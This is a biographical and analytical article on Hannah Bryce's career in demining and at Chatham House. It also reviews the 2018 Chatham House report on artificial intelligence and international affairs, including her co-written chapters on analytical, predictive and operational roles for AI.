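# Hannah Bryce: her career at Chatham House and her work on artificial intelligence

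## Bryce's career according to published biographical notes

Hannah Bryce is a specialist in humanitarian and security policy. She managed demining programmes in Sudan, South Sudan and Vietnam before joining Chatham House, a policy institute in London, in 2013. There she was assistant head of the International Security Department. Her name comes up in discussions of AI policy because of one Chatham House report, *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*, by Cummings, Roff and colleagues (2018). It covers how AI might affect warfare, the economy and human security (the safety of people rather than states) over the following 10 to 15 years. Bryce wrote the opening and closing chapters with Jacob Parakilas of the institute's US and the Americas Programme.

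Most of what is public about Bryce's career comes from two short biographical notes. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, published one in its list of participants for a Chatham House roundtable on 11 May 2017. The other is in the author notes of the online edition of the 2018 report *Disruption Anticipated*. Bryce left her post at some point in the thirteen months between the two notes.

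People usually write their own biographical notes. The participants on the Internet Society's list, or their offices, probably wrote theirs, since one Japanese official's entry is a bare CV with headings in capitals while others are chatty paragraphs. The notes are therefore good evidence for posts and degrees, because colleagues could easily have corrected mistakes, but poorer evidence for anything Bryce had no reason to mention to that audience.

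### Chatham House and the International Security Department

Chatham House is the everyday name of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, a registered charity that dates from 1920. Its researchers publish under their own names, and its publications carry a standard notice that the institute "does not express opinions of its own". The authors are responsible for the opinions. The recommendations in the 2018 report are therefore those of the five people who signed it, and the arguments in its first and last chapters are those of Bryce and Parakilas. The institute itself has no position on AI, although some writers use phrases like "Chatham House argues".

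In 2018 the ISD worked on cybersecurity, human security, weapons and new technology. Its research director, Patricia Lewis, is a nuclear physicist who had earlier run the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and VERTIC, a London body concerned with verifying arms control agreements. The department published *Humanitarian Engagement with Non-state Armed Groups* (MacLeod, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016), a collection on how aid agencies can deal with armed groups that control territory. In the same period its staff helped run an international commission on internet governance.

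Much of this was joint work with other parts of the institute. In its annual review for 2015–16, Chatham House cited the armed groups collection, a collaboration between the ISD and the International Law Programme, as an example of combining different kinds of expertise. The AI report was also a joint project, and its title page lists both the ISD and the US and the Americas Programme.

The department was still called the ISD in June 2018 but had been renamed the International Security Programme by 2022. Older biographies of Bryce therefore use a name that no longer appears on the institute's staff pages. Joyce Hakmeh, who specialises in cyber and technology policy, was deputy director of the programme from 2022 to 2025, according to her Chatham House profile. Another deputy director, Beyza Unal, covered outer-space security, quantum technologies and nuclear weapons policy, according to her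 Secure World Foundation profile. The current director, Marion Messmer, is an arms control specialist, according to her Chatham House profile.

### Education and demining

Bryce studied law at the London School of Economics, where she took an LLB, and international relations at Cambridge, where she took a Master of Studies. Both degrees appear only in the Internet Society's note, without dates. She could have taken the Cambridge degree before or after starting her first job, at any time up to May 2017.

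Before Chatham House, Bryce spent "several years" overseas in the humanitarian sector, mostly in mine action, which means clearing mines and other explosives for the benefit of civilians and teaching people about the danger. According to the Internet Society, she managed programmes in Sudan, South Sudan and Vietnam that had three kinds of team.

Manual demining teams search suspect ground on foot, working along narrow marked lanes with metal detectors and hand tools. They investigate every signal, though most turn out to be scrap. Explosive ordnance disposal teams deal with individual unexploded items, such as shells, grenades and aircraft bombs, which they either destroy where they lie or make safe enough to move. Mine risk education teams visit villages, schools and camps to teach people how to recognise, avoid and report explosives. This teaching matters most in places that clearance teams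 may not reach for years.

The same combination is still standard. The new programme in Sudan run by MAG, a demining charity, combines land surveys to find hazardous areas, clearance, and risk education. In Khartoum, where the UN's project services agency UNOPS works, clearance teams have been removing anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines from an area where children make up more than 43 per cent of the community. UNOPS also notes that explosives keep humanitarian organisations from reaching people who need help. The main project Bryce later led at Chatham House dealt with humanitarian access where armed groups were the obstacle.

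Neither MAG nor UNOPS mentions Bryce, and her employers in the three countries are unknown. UN agencies, charities and commercial contractors all run clearance programmes. Her later research interest in how well the UN performs as a humanitarian body is equally consistent with having worked for the UN and with having been frustrated as one of its partners.

The notes also give few dates. South Sudan became independent in July 2011, so if the Internet Society's note is read strictly, Bryce was there between that month and September 2013, when she started in London. But people often use the current name for work done in the south before independence, and that may well be the case here.

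### Posts at Chatham House

Bryce joined the ISD in September 2013, according to the Internet Society's note. The note then describes her role as assistant head, but doesn't state that Chatham House hired her for that job. The earliest dated evidence for the title is her signature under the preface to the collection by MacLeod and colleagues, from April 2016. Her title between those dates is uncertain.

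Both biographical notes say that during that period Bryce worked on the secretariat of the Global Commission on Internet Governance, which Chatham House and a Canadian institute launched in January 2014, four months after she arrived. The preface to the commission's final report, *One Internet* (2016), credits Bryce and Brenda Woods as "Commission Co-managers". Bryce may have come to Chatham House in a more junior post and taken on the commission from there, or she may have been assistant head throughout, but nothing published shows which.

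As assistant head, she managed the delivery of the department's projects and led the one on armed groups. The job was largely management, and Lewis directed the department's research. She also co-edited the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, an academic journal connected with the institute.

Her departure is easier to date. She was assistant head at the time of the roundtable on 11 May 2017 and "formerly" assistant head by the time the AI report came out on 14 June 2018. Mark Rowe's *Cyber comments*, which introduces an article of hers on the trade site Professional Security, also gives her title as assistant head. It probably dates from a little after the roundtable, since her article treats the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 as recent news. The World Economic Forum used the same title when it published her *Baby monitors, televisions, cars*, a piece on the security of internet-connected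 household devices, but its author line is undated, so it doesn't narrow the range.

That word could in principle cover a move to another job inside Chatham House. It more likely means that she had left the staff, because the other four authors all have a current post in their notes, including Parakilas, who was still deputy head of his programme. Bryce's only present-tense role is the co-editorship of the journal. (Chatham House marks the web page as updated in December 2020, but the notes appear to be those of the original report.)

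| Date | What is on record | Where |
|---|---|---|
| No dates; by May 2017 | Law degree from the London School of Economics; Master of Studies from Cambridge | Internet Society |
| "Several years" before September 2013 | Managed demining programmes in Sudan, South Sudan and Vietnam; employers unknown | Internet Society |
| September 2013 | Joined the ISD; first post unknown | Internet Society |
| Between January 2014 and June 2016 | Co-manager of the internet commission | Global Commission on Internet Governance |
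| April 2016 | Assistant head of the ISD; date of appointment unknown | MacLeod and colleagues |
| 11 May 2017 | Still assistant head; co-editor of the *Journal of Cyber Policy* | Internet Society |
| Between May 2017 and June 2018 | Left the post of assistant head; exact date unknown | No direct record |
| 14 June 2018 | Former assistant head; still co-editor of the journal | Cummings and colleagues |

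The sources consulted do not show any post that Bryce took up after June 2018. Her editorship ended at some point, since a later editorial board in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *About this journal* lists Emily Taylor as editor and Joyce Hakmeh as co-editor. The contents list for the January 2026 issue on RePEc, an index of research papers, calls Taylor and Hakmeh "former editors". Hannah Brice of Global Partners Digital, whose name differs by one letter, is a different person.

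### Research interests

Both notes list Bryce's research interests. Each list begins with human security, particularly explosive weapons, and includes women's place in the armed forces and the effectiveness of humanitarian organisations, especially the UN. The 2017 list also includes the politics of Sudan and South Sudan. The 2018 list, which is in the past tense, has cybersecurity and its policy implications instead.

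Bryce has published on some of these interests. *Women on the Front Line* (2017), Vix Anderton's essay on opening British infantry and armoured units to women, cites a Chatham House comment of 12 July 2016 that she and Bryce wrote on how the UK could integrate women into close combat roles. In the essay, Anderton argues that a Ministry of Defence review concentrated on physiology and largely passed over critical mass, the point at which a minority becomes normal within a group. One estimate she cites puts it at around 30 per cent. The ministry expected about 45 women a year to join the main close-combat units, far too few to approach that share.

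Neither list includes AI, but its absence from the 2017 list doesn't mean much. That list also omits cybersecurity, although Bryce was then co-editing a journal on the subject, had helped to manage a commission on the internet, and was about to meet a group of internet regulators and engineers. Since she left out a field in which she was plainly active, she could have left out AI as well.

The 2018 list is stronger evidence because it accompanied a report on AI, so any author with a background in the subject had good reason to mention it. Three of her co-authors did. M. L. Cummings directed the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke University, Heather Roff's interests included autonomous weapons, AI and robotics, and Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist* was researching AI at Oxford's business school. The closest thing in Bryce's note is her co-editorship of the journal, whose topics include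 autonomous weapons and other emerging technologies.

Parakilas's biographical note lists no work on AI either. He had worked on nuclear weapons, armed groups in the Middle East, and drug violence and the arms trade in Mexico. So two security generalists who had spent their careers on weapons and armed conflict wrote the report's introduction and conclusions, while the three authors with a record in AI or autonomous systems wrote the specialist chapters.

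## Her humanitarian and internet policy work before the AI report

Before the AI report, Bryce worked at Chatham House on internet policy and aid in war zones. In both areas she mostly organised and supported other people's research. The pieces in her own name are short and include a preface, an article on cybersecurity and the comment on women in close combat roles that she wrote with Anderton.

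### The project on armed groups

Bryce led a project on how states can engage with non-state armed groups so that humanitarian aid gets through, according to the Internet Society's note of May 2017. These groups use force to pursue their aims and don't belong to any state's army or police. Some run towns and see themselves as the next government, while others are little more than criminal gangs. An aid agency usually has to negotiate with them before it can reach civilians in their territory. If it can't negotiate, it either puts its staff at great risk or stays away.

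The UK's Department for International Development and the Swiss foreign ministry funded the work. Chatham House planned it as a contribution to the World Humanitarian Summit, a UN meeting in Istanbul in May 2016. The researchers wanted to know what makes dealings with armed groups effective, safe and sustainable, and they considered the views of states, aid organisations, civilians and the groups themselves. They commissioned four papers and planned meetings that would continue after the summit, which may be why Bryce was still leading the project a year later.

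The first publication was Keating and Lewis (2016), a January briefing titled *Towards a Principled Approach to Engagement with Non-state Armed Groups for Humanitarian Purposes*. They argued that such engagement depends heavily on states. A government at war may refuse to let aid workers talk to rebels because any talks look like recognition. A donor government may pay for aid while its counterterrorism laws make delivery legally risky. Many agencies wanted clear rules on when states would consent to contact, but Keating and Lewis thought it more realistic for states to keep discussing the principles behind their consent, with advice from aid organisations and sometimes from armed groups or their former members.

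Syria was the hardest case. Keating and Lewis cite estimates of between 1,000 and 6,000 armed groups there, many with no real chain of command, so fighters at the next checkpoint might not honour an agreement made with one commander. In his paper for the project, Andrew MacLeod cites UN figures from July 2015 showing 4.8 million people in need in besieged and hard-to-reach parts of the country, about 2.7 million of whom lived under Islamic State.

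Yet some governments had let aid through to people under their enemies' control, and Keating and Lewis wanted to know why. They suspected that money was part of the reason, since aid can provide revenue and patronage in a war economy. Agencies might be able to use that as leverage, though Keating and Lewis thought the ethics should be examined thoroughly first.

### Bryce's preface

The four papers came out in April 2016 in the collection by MacLeod and colleagues, with a three-page preface by Bryce. She starts from the law, which requires every party to a conflict to meet the needs of the civilians under its control and entitles aid organisations to offer impartial relief. Relief is impartial when need alone decides who gets help and the most urgent cases come first, whatever people's nationality, religion or politics.

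If an agency can't deal with the group that holds a district, civilians there get less help than equally needy people on the government's side of the front line, only because of where they live. Bryce takes this point from MacLeod's paper, and most of her argument depends on it. A barrier to talking with an armed group also determines which civilians get aid, even though it looks like a measure against the group.

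Counterterrorism law is one such barrier. When a government lists a group as terrorist, the law may restrict contact with it, and aid agencies often can't find out exactly what contact would be an offence. Bryce follows the legal scholar Ben Saul, another of the authors, in arguing that this uncertainty may be enough to keep agencies away, because they carry most of the risk. If so, a state could cut off aid to a district without prosecuting anyone.

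She offers no single remedy because the armed groups vary too much, and so do the people who respond to conflicts, who now include armies, politicians and sometimes the groups themselves. Drawing on Claudia Hofmann's paper, she says agencies can negotiate access for immediate deliveries, press a group to accept international norms on protecting civilians, or work to end the conflict through mediation. She expects a mixture to work best. She thinks refusing all contact may not improve a group's behaviour and will almost certainly isolate civilians further. She ends by warning that states and international organisations may unintentionally change the basic principles of humanitarian work if they let control of territory decide who gets aid.

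Most of these steps come from the four papers, and Bryce credits them by name, so the preface is better evidence of what she chose to stress than of original research. She also leaves out the strongest objection, that talks can give an armed group legitimacy. Keating and Lewis, who do address it, accept that contact may raise a group's political standing but think that refusing contact often does more harm to people. Their remark about aid as revenue raises another problem for the preface, since a deal that gets food to civilians may also help to pay the fighters. The preface therefore makes the case for engagement look simpler than the briefing does.

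### The landmine pledge

Bryce's main example comes from her old field, mine action. Only states can join the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, so even a willing armed group can't sign it. In 2000 Geneva Call, a non-governmental organisation, launched a substitute called the Deed of Commitment. Groups that sign it promise to give up anti-personnel mines completely and to cooperate in mine action.

By early 2016, 49 groups had signed. Bryce reports that the pledge had led to the destruction of stockpiled mines and improvised explosive devices, and that in some cases a group's signature had prompted the state concerned to join the treaty. She doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the government could no longer cite its enemy's mines to justify keeping its own.

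The example supports the claim that some armed groups will accept and act on a rule that is very hard to enforce against them, but it doesn't show how many do. Bryce's figure of 49 comes from Geneva Call's own website and counts signatures, which are easier to get than compliance. It is also small compared with estimates of the number of armed groups in Syria alone.

Landmines may also be an unusually favourable case, because outsiders can watch a group destroy its stockpile. In a footnote, Bryce gives 18 signatories for Geneva Call's 2010 deed on protecting children and 16 for its 2012 deed on sexual violence and gender discrimination. These newer deeds had had less time to attract signatures, but outsiders also find it much harder to check whether a group has kept such promises.

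### Credit for the project

Bryce's role in the project is less clear than the 2017 note suggests, because the acknowledgements in the two publications don't name a leader. Keating and Lewis credit Bryce and Ruma Mandal, of the institute's International Law Programme, with "substantive contributions" to the briefing. The April collection gives the same credit to Lewis, Bryce, Mandal and Keating. By then Keating had left his post as an associate director of Chatham House, so Bryce may have taken the project over from him. Or she may have run it from the start while two more senior colleagues were named as the briefing's authors.

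Joshua Webb and Charu Lata Hogg separately thank Bryce and five others for help with their paper on how aid agencies can find out what civilians in war zones want. It has more to do with technology than the other three papers. In the preface, Bryce picks out its argument that mobile phones make it easier to listen to civilians.

Webb and Hogg were more guarded. The UN had opened a call centre in Iraq in 2015, but its operators couldn't help with complaints about the government or sexual violence. Webb and Hogg also warned that fast-moving information can endanger the people who supply it.

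### The Global Commission on Internet Governance

Bryce's other large project, the commission, had far more people and money, but she contributed less to what it published. Chatham House and its Canadian partner, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, set it up in response to signs that the internet was fragmenting. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired its 29 members, who included the political scientist Joseph Nye and Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security. The commissioners were responsible for the recommendations. Bryce and Brenda Woods co-managed the secretariat under two co-directors, Lewis in London and Fen Osler Hampson in Canada. Each institute supplied a director, so each probably supplied a manager too.

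The commission's work included nine meetings around the world and about 50 research papers, according to *Improving Internet Governance* (Hampson 2018), a report to one of the funders. The Canadian institute and the polling firm Ipsos also ran two large surveys of internet users for the commission. Bildt and the head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, presented the final report in Cancún, Mexico, in June 2016.

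In that report, the Global Commission on Internet Governance described three possible futures for the internet. In the worst, crime, surveillance and clumsy regulation drive people to stop using it. In the middle one, some users benefit while more than three billion people stay offline. In the best, nearly everyone can use an open and secure network.

To achieve this, the commissioners proposed a "social compact". Citizens would give the state powers to keep them safe online, under clear laws with safeguards against abuse, and companies would protect their customers' data. Governments would stop asking for back doors, which are deliberate weaknesses that let the authorities read encrypted messages. The commissioners also warned of an "Internet of Threats" if manufacturers didn't build security into connected devices from the start.

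The project appeared in at least 1,825 media stories, but Hampson found it hard to show that any government had changed a policy because of it. The research papers had more than 81,000 page views, but nearly 38,000 of those came from advertising for a single paper.

AI was a small part of the commission's work. Hampson lists "algorithmic governance", which can mean either regulating algorithms or using them to govern, among the topics of a February 2016 meeting in California. The commissioners' worst-case scenario also included growing public concern about the secret use of algorithms to collect data on people's preferences.

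### The Journal of Cyber Policy

Chatham House and the publisher Routledge launched the *Journal of Cyber Policy* on 2 July 2015, while the commission was still at work. The peer-reviewed journal was intended for people who make decisions about cybersecurity, online privacy, surveillance and internet access. Chatham House's announcement, *Connecting the digital divides* (2015), named Caroline Baylon as editor, with Emily Taylor and Lewis as co-editors. Bryce became a co-editor later.

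Co-editing the journal brought her into regular contact with research on technology policy, which her humanitarian work would not have done. But co-editors work on other people's articles, so her name on the journal is poor evidence of her own views.

### The roundtable of May 2017

On 11 May 2017 Chatham House hosted an event for the Internet Society's 25th anniversary. According to the Internet Society's event page, *A Brave New World*, the organisers asked whether the internet was removing or deepening divisions in society. The event began with a public panel, followed by a closed roundtable for about 20 experts. Bryce is on the list of participants, but the list has more than 30 names, so it may include people from the public session.

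The closed session took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Internet Society's published summary, *A Brave New World* (2017), therefore can't show whether Bryce spoke or what she said.

Much of the discussion was about internet access and how people behave online. Women in Africa were 50 per cent less likely than men to be online. Participants from developing countries still saw the internet mainly as an opportunity, while the Western debate had turned to fake news and extremism. One argument was that the silent majority at a physical meeting restrains the loudest people by being there, but can't do this online because nobody sees it. Participants also disagreed about how far states should regulate the internet and whether its values were Western or universal.

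AI came up only in passing. One participant asked whether regulators should be able to inspect companies' algorithms for bias. Another described a shift from an "algorithm-less" world to an "algorithm-full" one. In a passage on building social values into machines, the summary also includes a prediction that bias in machine learning, where software learns patterns from data, will peak with autonomous systems. These remarks were more about social media than about weapons or diplomacy, the subjects Bryce covered a year later.

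The participants spent longer on the security of connected devices. They expected about 30 billion more to come online within ten years, many from companies that had never thought of themselves as computer businesses. Nobody had a good financial reason to make these products secure. One suggestion was that regulators focus on the cloud services that hold the devices' data, because regulators could never check every device.

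### The article on WannaCry

The WannaCry ransomware attack began the next day. It locked files on computers, demanded payment to release them, and disrupted hospitals across Britain's National Health Service. Bryce opens her article on WannaCry, which Rowe introduces, by observing that for many people the attack was the first real illustration of the scale and physical consequences of a cyberattack. Criminals had got in through a flaw in "retired" Microsoft software, which the company no longer routinely updated.

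She then argues that the world becomes more exposed to attacks of this kind as more smart household devices with weak or no security go online. Bryce's piece on the World Economic Forum's site has the same opening sentence and is probably the same article.

Her account of the cause was only partly right. Most of the infected computers turned out to run Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched two months before the attack, so the main problem was that owners had not installed the update. This arguably strengthens her case about devices, because if hospitals with technical staff didn't install a free update in time, the owner of a baby monitor is even less likely to, and the makers of many cheap devices never issue updates.

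## How the 2018 AI report was made and what Bryce contributed

The two chapters by Bryce and Parakilas fill ten of the AI report's 46 pages. Two of the three specialist chapters had been public for more than a year when the report came out. The report has no named editor or project leader, so any account of Bryce's part in organising it depends on indirect evidence.

### Timetable and funding

Chatham House (2017) published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, the first part of the report to appear, on 26 January 2017. It became Cummings's chapter. About two weeks later, Ivers (2017) drew attention to the paper in *Who will have the AI edge?* on the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Chatham House (2017) published Roff's chapter as *Advancing Human Security through Artificial Intelligence* on 11 May, the day of the internet roundtable.

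Cukier's chapter was new. He cites figures from August 2017, so he can't have finished it before then. The introduction and conclusions were finished later still. Both mention the Toronto Declaration, a statement on discrimination in machine learning that a group of non-governmental organisations opened for signature in May 2018, so somebody was revising them in the last few weeks before publication on 14 June. Bryce may already have left the staff by then, in which case Parakilas or an in-house editor could have made the additions.

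Cummings's chapter also changed between the two versions. The later one mentions a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car in Arizona in March 2018. It omits a sentence from Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017) about Google keeping its distance from military contracts, probably because the press had revealed, also in March 2018, that Google was helping the Pentagon to analyse drone footage.

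At least some of the report's funding came from Chatham House itself. In the acknowledgments, Cummings and colleagues credit its Director's Research and Innovation Fund with providing "the basis for funding the report", so there may have been other contributions. Cummings and Roff also thank the sponsors of their own research. Cummings's sponsors include NASA, the US Army, the US Air Force and the Office of Naval Research, though she criticises the Air Force and Navy for spending most of their aircraft budgets on a troubled piloted fighter. Roff's include the Canadian government and Google DeepMind, an AI company she cites twice in her footnotes, both times favourably.

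### What can be credited to Bryce

Jacob Parakilas and Hannah Bryce signed both the introduction and the conclusions, with Parakilas's name first in the introduction and Bryce's first in the conclusions. Each may have drafted the chapter that lists them first, or they may only have wanted equal billing. Nobody outside the project can tell which of them wrote a particular sentence, and both are responsible for both chapters.

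The unsigned executive summary gives the same six recommendations as the conclusions, in shorter form and often in the same words, so its writer either worked from that chapter or also wrote it. Bryce may therefore have written the summary, but the overlap doesn't prove it. The conclusions are the better source for quoting her on the recommendations.

Bryce and Parakilas took some of the substance of their recommendations from the specialists' chapters, and decided what to use and how to turn it into advice. The recommendation to fund humanitarian AI relies on Roff's discussion of planning software, and the one on cooperation between public and private developers follows from Cummings's account of the defence industry.

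Bryce probably also helped to run the project. It was her job to manage the delivery of the ISD's projects, and this one was joint with Parakilas's programme, so the two co-authors, one from each side, look like its project managers. The acknowledgments also suggest this. The three specialists each have their own, while a separate paragraph after the notes on Parakilas and Bryce thanks the people a project manager would thank, namely the peer reviewers, the fund and seven members of staff, including Lewis. But those thanks come only from "the authors", which could mean all five. Neither Cummings nor Roff thanked Bryce in 2017, though they thanked only their sponsors.

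Bryce had no visible part in the launch. On publication day Chatham House (2018) released a podcast episode in which Parakilas discussed the report. The institute's short guide to the recommendations, in *Artificial Intelligence in International Affairs*, credits the report to all five authors but carries only the names of Cummings and Roff (2018) in its byline, although it condenses a chapter signed by Bryce and Parakilas. Bryce was no longer on the staff, so her absence is little evidence of how much work she had done. There is no sign that she ever held a separate AI post at Chatham House.

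### AI in warfare

Cummings, one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots, flew for the Navy from 1988 to 1999 and then became an engineer. Her chapter depends on a distinction between automated and autonomous systems. An automated system follows fixed if-then rules, so the same input always produces the same output unless something breaks. An autonomous system estimates probabilities from sensor data and guesses the best action, so it may behave differently in the same situation. She wrote that, by this standard, nearly all military drones were still automated.

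To decide which jobs suit a machine, she adapts a scale by the engineer Jens Rasmussen and illustrates it with flying. The lowest level is skills, such as adjusting the controls to hold a course. The second is rules, such as turning to the manual when a fire light comes on. The third is knowledge, which people need when no rule fits. Her example is the airline captain who lost both engines over New York in 2009 and had to judge whether he could reach an airport or should land on the Hudson River. The highest level is expertise, the ability to judge quickly and well when much is uncertain.

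Computers are best at the bottom of the scale, because the task is repetitive and sensors can measure the result. People do better towards the top, where there is more uncertainty. A drone has a good chance of hitting a fixed target on a military base, and many countries already had missiles that could do so. She thought no machine at the time could find one particular person and make sure that the weapon would kill nobody else.

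Some of her evidence was old. She cites a 2014 paper in which software sorted images into 1,000 categories with 60–70 per cent accuracy, but the best systems were much more accurate by 2018. Her broader point holds up better. Software that has learned from examples may fail on something only slightly different from them, even if it scores highly on familiar images.

The second half of the chapter is about who employs the engineers. The car industry was spending three times as much on research and development as the aerospace and defence industry, and in 2015 Uber had hired 40 roboticists from a single university centre. Driverless cars began with a Pentagon research programme in 2004, but companies had since developed them much further than the military. Cummings feared that armed forces would end up with poorly tested systems or have to lease AI from companies such as Google and Amazon.

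She thought this was a more immediate problem than whether to ban autonomous weapons. A ban would also be hard to draft, because the software that guides a missile may closely resemble the software that guides a delivery drone.

### AI and human security

Roff was a senior research fellow in politics at Oxford who had also taught at the US Air Force Academy. Her chapter is the closest to Bryce's background, since much of it concerns aid and emergencies. She identifies three obstacles to protecting people in a crisis: responders don't see it coming, can't plan fast enough, and lack the means to act.

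On the first, she separates data from knowledge. Data are isolated facts that become information only when someone gives them meaning and context, and knowledge is built from that information. According to the executive summary, machines sort data well, but people are far better at knowledge. Roff is more hopeful about machines. She expects AI to help turn data into knowledge by finding patterns across sources that no analyst could read in full. Her main example is EMBERS, a system that forecasts events from tweets, news, satellite images and restaurant bookings. She reports 94 per cent accuracy up to eight days ahead, but she cites the project's own web page and doesn't explain what counted as a correct forecast.

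Roff suggests that AI could take over most of the work of the department that handled logistics for UN peacekeeping missions, which take six to twelve months to plan and field. Yet she blames the delay on the UN's approval process and a frozen budget. Planning software would help once a mission had been approved and funded, but it wouldn't get the Security Council to vote any sooner. She is more persuasive when she proposes that charities try the technology first, because they face fewer political obstacles.

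She also describes how AI can harm the people it is supposed to help. Software used in American courts to predict reoffending wrongly rated black defendants as higher risks, and judges considered those ratings at sentencing. The UN refugee agency was collecting fingerprints to prevent aid fraud, but a government could use the same records to persecute people. One refugee from Myanmar said he didn't know what the scanner was for and did what the agency wanted.

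As a remedy, Roff proposes judging each system by the philosopher John Rawls's principle that the least advantaged should benefit most. She also wants the technology to be open source, so that anyone can use and inspect it, and wants aid organisations to share more data while protecting it as strictly as possible. Sharing more data conflicts with protecting it strictly, as she partly recognises, and she leaves regulators to reconcile the two aims. Open-source software is also of limited use to a poor country that lacks the data to train it. Roff concedes this in a footnote, saying that governments and corporations hold most of the data.

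### AI and the economy

Cukier was a senior editor at *The Economist*, co-author of a 2013 book on big data and a member of Chatham House's Council. He expected AI to create a great deal of wealth but not to make its distribution more equal. The forecasts he collected ranged from about $1.5 trillion over ten years, in a Facebook-funded study, to $33 trillion a year, from Bank of America Merrill Lynch. He was clearly amused by the competition to produce the largest number and concluded only that the sums would be vast.

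Official statistics might miss much of the gain. If someone uses Google's free translation service instead of paying a translator, they are better off but measured output falls. Cukier also noted a growing productivity gap between a few companies and the rest. In a Bank of England analysis of 300,000 British firms, those in the 99th percentile produced seven times as much per worker as the typical firm.

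On jobs, he compares a well-known Oxford estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were susceptible to automation with an OECD figure of 9 per cent for its mostly rich member countries. Much of the difference arises because the Oxford researchers assessed whole occupations, while the OECD's looked at the separate tasks within each job, and most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate. Automation can also add jobs. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers rose because cloth became cheaper and people bought far more of it.

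Cukier was more worried about pay. British workers saw no substantial real wage gains from the industrial revolution until the 1840s, some 60 years after it began. Workers competing with cheap machines may have to accept lower pay to keep their jobs.

Poor countries may also find it harder to grow rich as Japan, South Korea and others did, by starting with cheap exports and moving up to cars and electronics. If robots make it cheap to manufacture at home, rich countries may stop buying those early exports. Even so, Cukier thought AI would probably leave the economic balance between nations much as it was, provided that countries adopted it at roughly the same pace, as they had with mobile phones. His conclusion depends heavily on that comparison, but a phone is useful to anyone who can afford it, whereas Cukier himself expected Africa and Latin America to lag in AI because they lacked data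 and algorithms.

### What the authors left out

The authors excluded medicine, public health and law, although they thought AI might transform all three. Roff does mention medicine, giving examples of software that diagnoses cancer and an application that alerts health inspectors to likely food poisoning outbreaks.

The use of AI to spread disinformation or interfere in elections was a more awkward omission. According to the executive summary, the issue drew public attention only towards the end of the work, and the writers intended to cover it in a follow-up. It is unclear whether they did. Bryce's departure had removed one of the two in-house authors. Isabella Wilkinson, a researcher at the institute, now includes disinformation among her subjects, but her Chatham House profile, *Isabella Wilkinson*, doesn't connect that work to the 2018 report.

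### Later AI work at Chatham House

Bryce had no known part in the institute's later work on AI, much of which came from outside her old department. In March 2026 Isabella Wilkinson, Alex Krasodomski and two colleagues argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis, so governments and companies should prepare for one now. Wilkinson used to work in the International Security Programme, formerly the ISD, but has since moved to the institute's Digital Society Programme. In June 2024 Krasodomski had edited a collection of nine essays, *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), for what was then the Digital Society Initiative. One essay considers what an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, might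 work on.

The security programme's own AI work is harder to date. Chatham House's undated staff notes list AI among Yasmin Afina's subjects. She was a research assistant there and was also writing a doctoral thesis on the law of using AI to select military targets. Nilza Amaral joined the department as an administrator in 2014, while Bryce was there, and later managed the programme. She has analysed what AI safety means for armed forces that adopt the technology, according to Chatham House's *Nilza Amaral*, which gives no date for the work.

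## What her chapters argue and how the arguments have held up

Bryce's public views on AI are known mainly from the two chapters she wrote with Parakilas in the report by Cummings and colleagues. She and Parakilas started from the view that politics, especially between states, is one of the hardest human activities to automate because it means weighing competing aims against each other. They expected AI to change what leaders know and how fast they decide, but they expected people to keep making the decisions.

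They wrote this in 2018, and either may have changed their mind since. Later events can show whether the text was right, but not what Bryce thinks now.

### Three roles for AI

Bryce and Parakilas divide the uses of AI in international affairs into analytical, predictive and operational roles. In an analytical role, AI looks for patterns in large amounts of data. Their main example is a set of sensors that check whether a country is complying with a treaty on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Monitoring the readings is tedious but takes a trained specialist, and boredom wouldn't affect a machine learning system. The system might raise many false alarms at first, but specialists would review and correct them, and Bryce and Parakilas expected its accuracy to improve quickly.

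A real treaty would be harder. Specialists who review alerts can correct false alarms, but they don't see the violations the system missed. Violations are also rare, so the system would have few examples to learn from, and a government that meant to cheat would try to make its activity look normal. If the sensors produced a million readings a year and the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the specialists would have 1,000 false alarms to check, perhaps without one real breach among them, and would be doing the kind of boring work the system was supposed to remove.

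AI in a predictive role might help negotiators forecast the other side's positions and tactics. Bryce and Parakilas were cautious about this, because algorithms were not necessarily more accurate than people and opponents might have them too. According to the unsigned executive summary, accurate and trusted systems could create a power gap between those who had them and those who didn't.

Their doubt about accuracy is now out of date. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But negotiators usually want to know what the other side will do *if* they make a particular offer. Alexander lists these conditional questions among the remaining challenges, so the negotiation example is still largely untested.

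Operational roles involve physical action, such as driving lorries, crewing ships or fighting. Bryce and Parakilas expected AI in these roles to affect diplomacy mostly indirectly. Replacing ship crews with machines wouldn't change how states deal with each other, but mass job losses could disrupt politics at home.

In all three roles, they thought AI would have to match people's performance at a similar cost before governments adopted it. They expected adoption to be gradual, with AI working alongside human analysts.

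### Centaurs and the Tesla crash

They called a team of human and machine a "centaur", after the half-man, half-horse of Greek myth. The machine processes the data, while the human spot-checks the results, corrects them and turns them into something policymakers can use. The US had already tried such teams for military purposes.

Their warning about centaurs draws on a May 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S in self-drive mode drove at full speed into the side of a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's sensors couldn't distinguish the white trailer from the sky in bright sunlight, so the car neither braked nor warned him. Investigators held the driver responsible because he had failed to supervise the car properly.

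Bryce and Parakilas found it hard to imagine a human driver making that mistake, but a computer never drives drunk or tired. Because people and machines make different kinds of error, a team of both can in principle catch both, if the interface between them works and everyone knows who is responsible for what.

Bryce and Parakilas relied on a January 2017 newspaper report about the first official inquiry. In September 2017 a second agency, the US National Transportation Safety Board, also criticised Tesla's design, which had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. They don't mention this finding, although it would have helped their argument because the agency partly blamed the interface.

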